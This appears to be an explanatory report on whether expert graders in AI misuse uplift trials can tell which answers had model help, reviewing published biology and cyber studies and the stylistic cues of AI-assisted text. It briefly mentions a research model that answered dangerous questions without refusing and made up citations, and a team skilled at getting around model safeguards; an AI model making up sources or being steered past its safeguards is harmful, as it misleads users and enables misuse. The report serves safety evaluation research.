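# Can graders tell which answers had AI help? Unblinding in misuse uplift studies

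## What is a misuse uplift study, and why are its graders kept blind?

A misuse uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task that could contribute to serious harm, such as planning work with a dangerous virus or breaking into a computer network. Researchers compare the performance of people with and without the model, and the difference is the "uplift". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is slightly misleading, because the difference can be zero or negative.

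Most of these studies are randomized controlled trials, the design that medical researchers use to test drugs. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Fifteen of the studies were randomized trials that compared people with and without a language model. Seven were about worst-case misuse by an attacker, while others were about more ordinary subjects such as software engineering and medicine. The median study had 110 participants.

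Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and for a while developers could often rely on benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of questions put to the model alone. If a model did worse than human experts on a biology benchmark, that helped to rule out the worst risks. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, so benchmarks alone are no longer enough. A high score on exam questions doesn't show what a person could do with the model's help, so finding that out requires a study with human participants.

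### How a study runs

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they begin by recruiting stand-ins whose skills match those of the attackers they have in mind. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied novices. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. The AI developer Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes trials with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or defense.

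Next, the researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the groups, called arms. People in the AI arm get the model plus the internet, while people in the control arm usually get only the internet. Random assignment makes the arms alike, on average, in skill and motivation, so the researchers can attribute a later difference in performance to the model. They also have to keep the control arm from using AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results, but 4 of the 76 control participants still reported using AI occasionally.

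The participants then do the task, which in many misuse studies is to write a plan or a protocol (a step-by-step laboratory procedure). Anthropic has run trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan, and biodefense experts graded the results.

A grader scores each document against a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and how many points each element earns. In one of the Mythos Preview trials, participants had 16 hours to write a protocol. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. Protocols from the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The internet-only control arm had six people.

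Finally, the researchers subtract the control arm's average score from the AI arm's average score. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on one set of virology questions scored from 0 to 1, novices with language models averaged 0.277 and novices without them averaged 0.051. The uplift was therefore about 0.23. Researchers also adjust for differences between tasks and participants and report how uncertain the estimate is.

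Those virology questions came with a list of statements to mark as true or false, so a computer could score them. Some cybersecurity studies have a similarly clear outcome. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 participants a series of hacking challenges and looked at who completed them, so nobody had to judge the participants' writing.

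A written plan is harder to score. People can describe the same workable procedure in very different words, and several different procedures may work. Only someone who knows the field can tell whether a step that seems to be missing is an error or something any trained person would take for granted, and whether an odd choice of method is a blunder or a clever shortcut. In a second Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists used the model to write long open-ended plans, and experts found technical gaps in even the plans that graders rated highest. A layperson or a simple answer key would probably have missed many of those gaps.

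A detailed rubric leaves graders less room for judgment, but they still have to decide whether a vague sentence earns its point, and their expectations can affect that decision.

### Who can be blind, and to what

Medicine has long used blinding to limit the effect of expectations on results. SPIRIT's *Blinding (masking)*, part of a guideline for writing clinical trial protocols, describes blinding as keeping group assignments hidden after participants have been assigned. People who know which treatment a patient had may measure the outcome differently, it explains, particularly when the outcome is subjective. The guideline also discourages vague terms such as "double blind" and recommends stating exactly who is blind. That advice suits uplift studies well because blinding differs among participants, graders and analysts.

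Participants cannot be blinded, because they know whether they are using a language model. A drug trial can give its control group a sugar pill, but Zhang and colleagues note that no placebo exists for a language model. Participants in the AI arm may therefore try harder because they expect to do well, and those in the control arm may become discouraged. According to Paskov and colleagues, the main choice in interpreting such results is whether to treat behavior driven by expectations as a distortion to minimize or as a realistic part of how people use AI.

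Analysts, who run the statistics, are easy to blind because they can write their code before anyone tells them which arm is which. Blinding guards against choices, such as whom to exclude or which statistical model to use, that happen to favor the result they hoped for.

A grader is blinded if they don't know which arm of the study an answer came from. They become unblinded when they learn the arm or correctly suspect it. Researchers usually blind graders by replacing the names and arm labels on the answers with codes and shuffling the answers.

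Hong and colleagues applied this kind of procedure thoroughly. Each participant had a random-looking code. Two coordinators who had no part in the design, assessment or analysis collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from both arms into batches so that staff could not infer the arm from when a sample arrived. But laboratory instruments did most of the measuring, and the samples were mostly physical things, such as tubes of cells, which look the same whether the participant learned the technique from a chatbot or a video.

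Removing the labels from a written plan may not hide whether a model helped, because the grader can still see any paragraphs the participant pasted from the model or habits they picked up from it. These style cues are aspects of length, layout, vocabulary or polish that suggest a model helped, whatever the technical merit of the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that responses from people with model access were about 38 words longer on average, and that step-by-step lists were more common by 22 percentage points. They concluded that these responses often contained text that a model had generated, and not just ideas it had supplied. Such averages do not prove that a grader could pick out any single answer, but they do show that a visible difference between the study's arms remains after the labels are removed.

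Removing labels therefore blinds graders formally, but they may still be able to tell which answers had AI help. SPIRIT warns against giving all patients in one trial group the same code, because a single slip then reveals every patient's assignment. A recognizable chatbot style could work like a shared code, because a grader who decides that tidy headings and bullet points mean "AI" can apply that rule to every remaining answer.

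### Three reasons an AI-arm answer can score higher or lower

Even if graders notice which answers had AI help, their scores may still be right, and any gap between the arms may have another cause. A harmless invented example helps to separate these possibilities.

Imagine that a study asks people to plan a school experiment on whether baker's yeast produces gas faster in warm water than in cool water. A participant in the control arm writes:

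*Nine bottles, same yeast, sugar, water. Balloon on each. Three at 20 °C, three at 30, three at 40. Measure round balloons every 10 min for an hour. Compare averages.*

A participant in the AI arm hands in a plan with the same nine bottles, temperatures and measurements. This plan fills most of a page. It opens by restating the question and has bullet points under the headings "Materials", "Procedure" and "Analysis". Because the steps in the two plans are the same, a grader who considered only the steps would give both the same mark, say 12 out of 20.

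Now suppose the model had also improved the plan's content by suggesting three extra bottles without yeast, one at each temperature. Air expands as it warms, so some of the swelling in the balloons has nothing to do with yeast, and the extra bottles would show how much. If the AI-arm plan earns two more points for this improvement, those points are real uplift, which is what the study is designed to measure.

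Style can affect scores directly. A grader who has never heard of chatbots may still score the longer of the two plans higher, even though their steps are identical. Its headings make each rubric item easy to find, whereas the grader may skim past "every 10 min" in the terse version. Or the long plan may simply feel more thorough. Even perfect blinding would not remove this effect, because it doesn't depend on the grader thinking about AI.

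The **belief effect** is the change in score that comes from believing an answer had AI help, with the answer itself unchanged. For example, a grader who sees headings and thinks a chatbot helped might take points off, assuming the participant copied text without understanding it, or might look harder for errors. Alternatively, the grader might trust the model to have got the details right and accept a vague step. In principle, researchers could isolate the effect by giving the same answer to two groups of graders and telling only one group that a model had helped.

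Of the three effects, only the belief effect is unblinding bias, because it alone depends on what the grader thinks about the arm. It can raise or lower the score. Suppose the AI-arm plan earns two points for including the extra bottles and one for its layout, but a suspicious grader deducts two. The study would then report an uplift of one point, although the improvement in content was worth two. If a trusting grader added two points instead, the reported uplift would be five.

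It is less clear whether the direct effect of style should count as an error. If the aim is to measure what people know, a bonus for headings distorts the result. But someone has to carry the plan out, and a well-organized page may be easier to follow at the bench. Longer and more structured text is not always clearer, though. Zhang and colleagues found that responses from the AI arm scored slightly lower on clarity. Telling content from style is also an old problem in this field. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) left open whether model users' higher completeness scores reflected more complete answers or just more writing.

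Distinguishing the three matters because each needs to be handled differently. Hiding the arm more effectively can reduce the belief effect, but it won't change a grader's preference for bullet points. A study should not correct for better content, because that is part of the uplift it is meant to measure.

### What depends on the estimate

A biased estimate can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. If graders reward text they think is AI-assisted, the developer may restrict a model that gives attackers little help, depriving people who have legitimate uses for it. If graders punish such text, a model that does help attackers may look harmless. The second error seems more worrying, since the harm could be very large and readers couldn't detect the error from the published result.

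In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists uplift trials among the evidence it uses to decide a model's level of risk, though it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. Beyond the release decision, the risk assessment informs whether and how the company continues to train a model, according to the Mythos Preview card. Outside the companies, METR reports that the trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant uplift on its main outcome, led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

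Expert opinion is also becoming more important. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many of the tests that Anthropic could score objectively, and the company acknowledged that its conclusions rely increasingly on subjective judgments. A larger trial would not by itself correct for biased graders. Adding participants averages out luck, such as an unusually gifted control arm, but if graders mark down everything that looks like a chatbot's work, the bias remains however many answers they grade.

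How much a grader's bias matters depends on which groups are being compared. In the Mythos Preview protocol trial, Anthropic's threshold for notable performance was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and participants using the model averaged 4.3. Graders' bias about chatbots would have had to shift the average by 2.5 critical failures per protocol to change that result, which seems unlikely. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 is also fairly safe if the two models write alike, because graders would be equally likely to suspect AI help in both sets of protocols. A comparison between an AI arm and an internet-only arm is more vulnerable to bias, because the style cues appear mostly in the AI arm.

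## How have published uplift studies blinded their graders, and did they check that it worked?

OpenAI reported in January 2024 that the experts who scored its uplift study did not see whether a model had helped with an answer. Few studies report this. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe the grading of a study at the research organization RAND in some detail, but they do not report what the graders knew about the arms. Anthropic describes trials without mentioning blinding in six system cards from May 2025 to September 2026, including the *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers did not report collecting arm guesses, which are graders' recorded guesses about which arm a piece of work came from, for any of the nine studies below.

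| Study | Participants | Who graded | Were graders blind to the arm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 12 main teams of three: 8 with a model, 4 without | Eight experts in biology or security | Not reported |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 100 people, half with a model | One expert; a second confirmed the scores and an automated grader checked them | Yes, the human graders |
| Anthropic, acquisition trial, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10, with and without a model | Deloitte | Not reported |
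| Anthropic, virology protocol trial, late 2025 | 10 with a model, 11 without | Not reported (Deloitte designed the rubric) | Not reported |
| Anthropic, creative biology trial, February 2026 | 20 people in two arms | Several experts, independently | Not reported |
| Anthropic, virology protocol trial, April 2026 | 12 with the new model, 10 with an older one, 6 with neither | Not reported | Not reported |
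| Anthropic, scenario trial, April 2026 | 10 people, all with a model | Several outside experts, independently | No control arm |
| Anthropic, chemistry trial, June 2026 | 7 with a model, 3 without | Outside experts, independently | Not reported |
| Anthropic, crop-protection exercise, September 2026 | 5 teams, all with a model | Independent experts | No control arm |

Studies marked "not reported" may still have blinded their graders. Replacing names with codes is so routine that a writer could easily leave it out, and developers often deliberately keep their accounts of dangerous tasks short. Some uplift studies also have little need for blind graders. Zhang and colleagues used questions that a computer could score, and Hong and colleagues took most of their measurements with laboratory instruments.

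### OpenAI's blind graders and longer answers

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five research tasks. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and a rubric for each, based on what an ideal answer would contain.

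A Gryphon virologist with over a decade of relevant experience then scored every answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI also checked them with an automated grader. The second expert probably caught some careless mistakes. But confirming existing scores is less independent than scoring from scratch, and two experts who notice the same tidy headings may well both conclude that an answer had AI help. OpenAI did not report asking either expert which answers they suspected of it.

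Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although it noted that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

Grader bias could greatly distort gains this small. If the graders gave AI-arm answers an extra half point because of how they looked, the bias would account for more than half of the experts' gain in accuracy and all of the students'. If they took half a point off, the experts' true gain would be nearly 1.4 points. Without the graders' guesses about which arm each answer came from, it is hard to know whether either possibility deserves attention.

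The accuracy rubric may also have magnified the effect of small grading judgments. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because in practice those steps would fail too. A grader who overlooks a preliminary step in a terse answer, or assumes it is there in a fluent one, may therefore change the credit for all the more advanced steps in that part.

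OpenAI did notice that answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to include more details relevant to the task, a difference that its blinding could not hide. The company suggested that language models tend to write at length, and that a long answer is likely to contain more relevant information. People who search the web may find a detail, and even consider it important, but not write it down. This explanation has little to do with what participants knew, so OpenAI left open what the gain in completeness meant.

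Anthropic later met the same problem in an automated virology evaluation with no human participants. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the earlier Opus 4.7's 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to the newer model's shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the rubric explicitly rewarded, and did not regard it as a real loss of ability. A rubric can evidently favor longer answers even without a human grader who might suspect AI help.

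In OpenAI's study, the students used the standard GPT-4, while the experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI reviewed a small sample of conversations and found that the research version wrote longer lists (18 items compared with 10 in one example), gave more statistics and cited sources more readily, though some were made up. The experts therefore had both the model with the more conspicuous style and the larger gain in accuracy. This may be a coincidence, since a model that doesn't refuse is more useful and experts may be better at using what it tells them. Asking graders to guess each answer's arm would have shown whether they recognized the experts' AI-assisted answers more often than the students'.

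The graders could not have recognized every answer from the AI arm. Some people in that arm relied on the model exclusively, but others didn't use it at all, so their answers would have contained no model text for a grader to notice.

### RAND's panel discussed the plans before scoring them

In the RAND study, teams of three played attackers and wrote an operational plan over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person. Four of the 12 main teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a 9-point scale, where 1 meant unworkable and 9 meant flawless.

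Mouton and colleagues used a form of the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion. Each adjudicator first scored the plans alone. The panel then met for two days. For each plan, the adjudicator who gave the lowest score explained that score, then the one who gave the highest did the same, and the others added anything missing. After that, everyone submitted a final score.

A discussion like this helps expose mistakes, because an expert who missed a fatal flaw will hear about it from someone who noticed it. It can also spread suspicions about which plans had AI help. If one adjudicator remarks that a plan reads as if a chatbot wrote it, the other seven hear this before they settle on a score, and one person's guess may influence all eight final scores. There is no evidence that this happened at RAND. Mouton and colleagues suggested that future panels save time by discussing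 only the plans on which they strongly disagree, which would also leave fewer chances for suspicions to spread.

Two of the adjudicators worked at RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon Scientific, and all 45 people who wrote the plans came from those two organizations. An adjudicator might also have recognized a colleague's writing or heard at work which team had which tools. Mouton and colleagues do not report whether they took precautions against this.

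Plans from teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans from teams without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Scores fell by more than that during grading, dropping over half a point on average between the first scores and the final ones, although Mouton and colleagues describe the changes as modest and say that the panel mostly agreed from the start.

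The highest score in the study, 5.24, went to an extra team of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards. The team finished late, so only four adjudicators scored its plan and the panel never discussed it. If discussion had lowered its score by the usual half point, the plan would have ranked below another team's, which scored 5.11.

Bias from unblinding probably did not change RAND's conclusion, if only because the study was too small to detect a difference of less than about one point. If adjudicators had recognized the AI-assisted plans and marked them down by half a point, the true effect of the models would have been a gain of about 0.3 points, still far too small to detect with 12 teams.

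The plans may also have contained fewer style cues than similar work would today. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users often went back to searching the web. A document that three people worked on for weeks is also likely to contain less pasted text than one that somebody wrote alone in an afternoon.

### Anthropic's trials rely on outside graders and small arms

A July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It listed "None" for OpenAI, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study 18 months earlier. Anthropic has published several more trials since the comparison, so a large part of the public evidence depends on how Anthropic's graders worked.

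In the trial that the Institute cited, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded them with a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the control arm, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4. The uplift ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53. Under Anthropic's analysis, a ratio of 2.8 or less would have kept risk acceptable, but the company considered 2.53 too close to that limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

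The ratio is very sensitive to how graders score the control arm. With the AI arm at 63%, the ratio reaches 2.8 if the control arm's average falls from 25% to 22.5%. A grader who is slightly harsh on brief, untidy plans could lower the control average by that much without changing any score in the AI arm. Anthropic knew that human scoring can be unreliable, and for that reason it rated the reliability of scores as low on a separate set of 33 questions that outside experts graded by hand.

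Anthropic counted critical failures as well as points in its later virology protocol trials. This should make layout less important, because a grader has to identify an error that would ruin the procedure, not just form an overall impression. But graders still have to decide how to interpret missing details, and this affects people who write tersely more.

The bigger difficulty is comparing trials of different lengths. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial, four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and three in the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In its Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic sensibly compared each AI arm with the control arm from the same trial, which gave an uplift of 1.97 times for Opus 4.5 and 1.82 for Opus 4.

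Timing can also reveal which arm a protocol came from. In April 2026, Anthropic compared people who used Mythos Preview with a group that had used Opus 4.6. It had already published the Opus 4.6 group's results in February, so graders probably scored the two groups' protocols at different times. If graders receive a batch while a developer is preparing to release a new model, and every protocol in it comes from someone who used that model, removing names and labels will not keep them blind. Mixing in protocols from other arms would solve this, but Anthropic does not report how it assembled the batches.

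Someone appears to have rescored some of the work. The group that used Opus 4.5 had an average score of 0.668 in that model's system card but 0.61 in Anthropic's next account, and its critical failures fell from 5.8 to 5.6. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but it had mentioned asking more virology experts for feedback on the trial, which may be why. If the protocols were the same, rescoring them lowered the average by nearly 0.06, which is more than the 0.02 difference between the groups that used Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

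A moderate grading bias matters much less with Anthropic's newer, lower threshold than with its original one. Anthropic originally treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important warning sign, and the Opus 4.5 group was only a little more than one failure away from that. In February 2026 the company lowered the threshold to 1.8, after deciding that this figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory.

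The April trial offers one small clue about whether graders penalize text that looks AI-written. Besides the participants' protocols, it included five that AI agents using Mythos Preview produced without a human participant. These should have had the strongest style cues, yet they averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for people who used the model. A severe penalty for AI-sounding text would probably have raised the agents' average. But five protocols are very few, and the agents had extra tools, so their work may have deserved an even better result than it got.

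Anthropic's creative biology trial left graders more room for opinion because its task was more open-ended. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology, some with the model and some without, had up to 20 hours to write reports on new biological workflows. Several experts, including former government personnel, graded the reports independently, so one grader's suspicions could not sway the others. The AI arm scored about twice as high as the control arm. But creativity grades seem especially likely to be affected by who the grader thinks had AI help. A grader may find an idea less original if they think a chatbot came up with it.

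### Some graders had to know about the model

In its April 2026 scenario trial, Anthropic gave all ten biologists Mythos Preview and didn't try to hide this from graders. It had decided that the result would be notable if graders judged even one plan to be both credible and substantially uplifted by the model, but no plan met that standard.

A grader who is asked how much a model uplifted a plan knows that a model was used. The trial had no control arm, so there was nothing to conceal and this isn't a failure of blinding. But the grader has to estimate what the same biologist would have written without help, which a control arm would have made unnecessary. That estimate will depend on what the grader thinks of language models. Someone who considers them powerful may give the model credit for the participant's good idea, while a skeptic may assume that an idea from the model was the participant's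 own.

The graders may have seen the participants' conversations with the model, or some other account of how the participants worked, as well as the finished plans. They noted cases in which the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it, and it would be hard to tell from a plan alone who had the idea first.

In June 2026, Anthropic included a control arm of only three people in a chemistry trial. Anthropic reports that outside experts graded the work on the same uplift scale it uses when experts test a model directly. The scale runs from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. This scale is better suited to rating a source of advice than a chemist's own work, and a grader who uses it will naturally wonder what kind of advice the chemist had. A grader who misjudged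 one person in the control arm by three points would move the arm's average by one point.

The same card includes an exercise on a beneficial task, in which biologists worked with specialists in language models to protect a crop against a hypothetical disease. The teams took 16 hours to produce their plans, and graders estimated that this would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. The comparison may be roughly right, but it again depends on graders' estimates of what would have happened without the model, which ranged from 40 to 95 days.

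### The closest anyone came to a check

Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams for its September 2026 card. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had biologists with more general backgrounds. Anthropic reports that the graders "could not reliably distinguish specialist from generalist submissions", and that the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

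Every team had the model, so this finding doesn't show whether graders can recognize AI help. It resembles a test of blinding only in that it concerns whether graders can tell from a document what kind of team produced it. If anything, the model may have made the documents look more alike.

Five submissions are also too few to show much about whether graders could tell the specialist teams from the others. A grader who picked two of the five teams at random would identify both specialist teams one time in ten, so even a perfect answer from one grader would be only modest evidence of that ability. A wrong answer would be even weaker evidence that the grader lacked it. Anthropic does not report whether it asked the graders to guess or drew its conclusion from their scores. If it did ask, it could similarly ask graders in a trial with a control arm to guess which arm each submission came from.

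### Why practitioners call blinding a partial remedy

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also discussed blinding outcome assessors or data analysts, mainly as a partial remedy for the effects of participants' expectations. The remedy is only partial because those expectations have already affected the answer by the time a grader reads it. If someone in the control arm gave up early, a blind grader will correctly give the unfinished plan a low score.

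Paskov and colleagues class these expectancy effects among the problems that trials in other fields also face, but whose usual solutions are inadequate when the treatment is a language model. Their list of nine challenges for uplift studies does not include graders recognizing AI-assisted writing, which is a weakness of the remedy. They may have left it out because the interviews covered many kinds of study, including some in fields where researchers can often measure the outcome without asking anyone to judge an essay.

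The interviews help explain why so little information about blinding is available. One practitioner complained that system cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out a long planning exercise. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, although Paskov and colleagues had approached others.

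Security is a good reason to withhold a task or a rubric, but not to leave out how the graders worked. OpenAI kept its task list and full rubrics private but still explained its blinding in one sentence. It could have added a sentence on how often the graders correctly guessed which arm an answer came from, without revealing anything about biology.

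## Which features of an answer show that a language model helped?

Graders usually have only the answer itself from which to judge whether a model helped. Several features differ on average between text from people with a model and text from people without one, but some are much better than others for judging whether a particular answer had help.

Researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve) to describe how well a measure separates individual AI texts from human ones. It is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen AI text above a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1.

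### Length and layout

Chatbots probably write long, tidy answers in part because people reward them for it. During training, developers show annotators pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict the annotators' choices, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 of these comparisons. When only one answer contained a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The researchers also rewrote answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. Preference models favored the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%.

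*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) offers a further explanation for headings and bullet points, tracing them to markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that models pick up in training. On this account, a model that has to write plain prose still tends to break its sentences into parts, and uses em dashes to do it. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found em dashes in the Discussion sections of 23.5% of clinical preprints on the server medRxiv in the third quarter of 2025, roughly triple the share before chatbots arrived. But most preprints still had none, and some authors used them long before ChatGPT, so a grader who treated every em dash as proof of AI help would often be wrong.

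Length is the easiest cue to measure, and OpenAI noticed it in its own uplift study. However, answer length depends on the model. Developers have tried to correct preference models' known bias toward long answers, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some of the best preference models now overcorrect, penalizing wordy answers even when they are right. Anthropic's Mythos 5 gave shorter answers than its predecessor, possibly as a result of this kind of correction. Graders who learned in 2024 to associate long answers with chatbots may need to stop relying on that cue.

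### Overused words

Researchers have measured vocabulary more thoroughly than any other cue. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) compares how often words appeared in 14.4 million biomedical abstracts with how often they would have been expected to appear, based on earlier years. The method comes from epidemiology, where researchers estimate a pandemic's death toll by comparing actual deaths with expected deaths.

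The study used each word's trend from 2021 to 2022 to project the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it. The ratio of the actual share *p* to the projected share *q* identifies rare words that became much more common, while the gap *p* − *q* identifies common words that became more common still. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected, and the share containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected. Earlier surges had consisted mostly of nouns for new subjects, such as "coronavirus". The 319 style words that surged in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject.

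Training on human preferences may again be responsible. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which human evaluators favored many of the same words. The paper's explanation is tentative, and the evaluators' age or the rating task may also matter.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) extended the method to the full text of 1.2 million papers. The gap *p* − *q* understates how many authors used a model, because some would have used the word anyway. A better minimum is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). For example, the trend before ChatGPT implied that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain the word "these" (*q*), but 50% did (*p*). The minimum is therefore 0.17/0.67, or about 25% of abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues then used large sets of words instead of one, and estimated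 that 89% of papers showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025.

This makes vocabulary a less useful cue for graders in biology, since these words won't stand out if most of the papers they read contain them. The cue also seems weakest in the kind of text that misuse studies often ask for. In 255-word passages, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI help in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections, and a laboratory protocol is much more like a Methods section.

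Words that strongly suggest a model's help are often too rare to help graders judge a single answer, and more common words are weaker evidence. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) estimates the probability that a model's influence explains a given use of a word in abstracts from journals published by MDPI. For "underscore" in 2025, the probability was 97%, but only 2.5% of abstracts contained the word. "Crucial" appeared in 7.9% of abstracts, but the probability was only 58%.

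### Polish and tone

A plan with no typos, an even and formal tone, and the same confidence about every step may also look like a chatbot's work. A little AI help can produce this effect. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes research by Abdulhai and colleagues, who asked models to make minimal edits or to correct only the grammar. The models still made the writing more formal and impersonal and sharply reduced the use of the first person.

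*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured polish more directly by comparing 45 published computer science abstracts with AI-written abstracts of the same papers. The AI versions did better on sentence structure and on making clear who was doing what, but worse on coherence, which includes how well a text connects its sentences and introduces new information. All three differences were about half a standard deviation, which is large enough to detect across many abstracts but too small to identify most AI-written ones individually.

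How well polished writing indicates AI help will depend on who is in the study. Before ChatGPT, authors in countries where most people aren't native English speakers used words typical of language models much less often than authors in English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them almost equally often, according to Holzwarth and colleagues. A model may therefore change a non-native speaker's writing more visibly than a fluent PhD's. Typos are a poor cue for either writer, since anyone in the control arm can use a spelling checker.

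Uniform confidence is harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues found that people with models expressed confidence 33 percentage points more often, but they counted remarks about how people felt, such as being sure after double-checking, and these seldom appear in protocols.

### Timelines, tool lists and citations

An expert can also look for cues in what a plan proposes. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), reviewers of physics proposals said they suspected AI when they saw round-number timelines, irrelevant tools or no citations, among other things.

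A model would produce such plans partly because it lacks details about the setting unless somebody supplies them. A chatbot asked to plan the yeast experiment from earlier might allow one week for preparation, two for measurements and one for analysis. A teacher who has run the experiment might allow nine days because the school has only one water bath and another class needs it on Tuesdays. The model's training may also encourage generalities. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that preference models favored answers with many broad claims over answers with a few specific ones, and disagreed with most human judges in over half of those comparisons.

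But a novice who has never run the experiment would probably also estimate its timeline in whole weeks. Timelines and tool lists may distinguish experienced people from inexperienced ones better than they distinguish participants who had AI help from those who didn't, especially in a study where everyone is a novice.

Citations can mislead graders too. Zhang and colleagues found that people with models listed about 0.38 more sources per response, so a missing reference is not a dependable sign of AI help. An invented reference is much stronger evidence, but the grader has to look it up to learn that it is invented. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to find subtler signs. It judges a document's ideas from an outline, so rewording the document has little effect on the result. The detector associates AI with figures that lack the context needed to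 check them and with claims that go beyond their evidence, and human authors with specific sources and discussion of drawbacks.

Many of these cues are also faults. If a timeline is unrealistic, a grader should take points off whoever wrote it.

### AI-written text and AI-edited text

Participants in the AI arm are allowed to use a model, but they choose whether and how to use it. Some paste in whole paragraphs from the model, others rewrite its output, some only ask it questions, and a few ignore it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 80.5% of participants with models asked for a direct answer at some point, and 76.6% asked for explanations.

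Using a language model only to ask questions may leave little trace in an answer. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) compared essays by students who had learned about a topic with a language model or with a search engine, and found no significant difference in length or complexity. The essays written after searching contained more plagiarized text. People in a control arm can paste polished, impersonal prose from a website, and a grader might mistake it for a chatbot's. In another essay experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people rarely copied directly from the model, but between 64% and 94% of those who had one wrote essays whose text overlapped with its responses, depending on when they got access and how much time they had.

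Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested whether a model leaves the same traces when it writes as when it edits. They collected about 5,000 human texts, including encyclopedia articles, how-to guides and scientific abstracts, and had eight models write about 40,000 more. Three of the models also edited 1,000 of the human texts in response to 31 instructions, producing over 270,000 edited versions. They measured 14 features of each text, such as sentence length, punctuation and readability.

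Lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and entropy (how evenly a text uses its different words) distinguished AI-written text most consistently. Lexical diversity averaged two standard deviations higher in AI text, and entropy was one standard deviation higher. A simple statistical classifier that used all 14 features achieved an AUC of 0.97.

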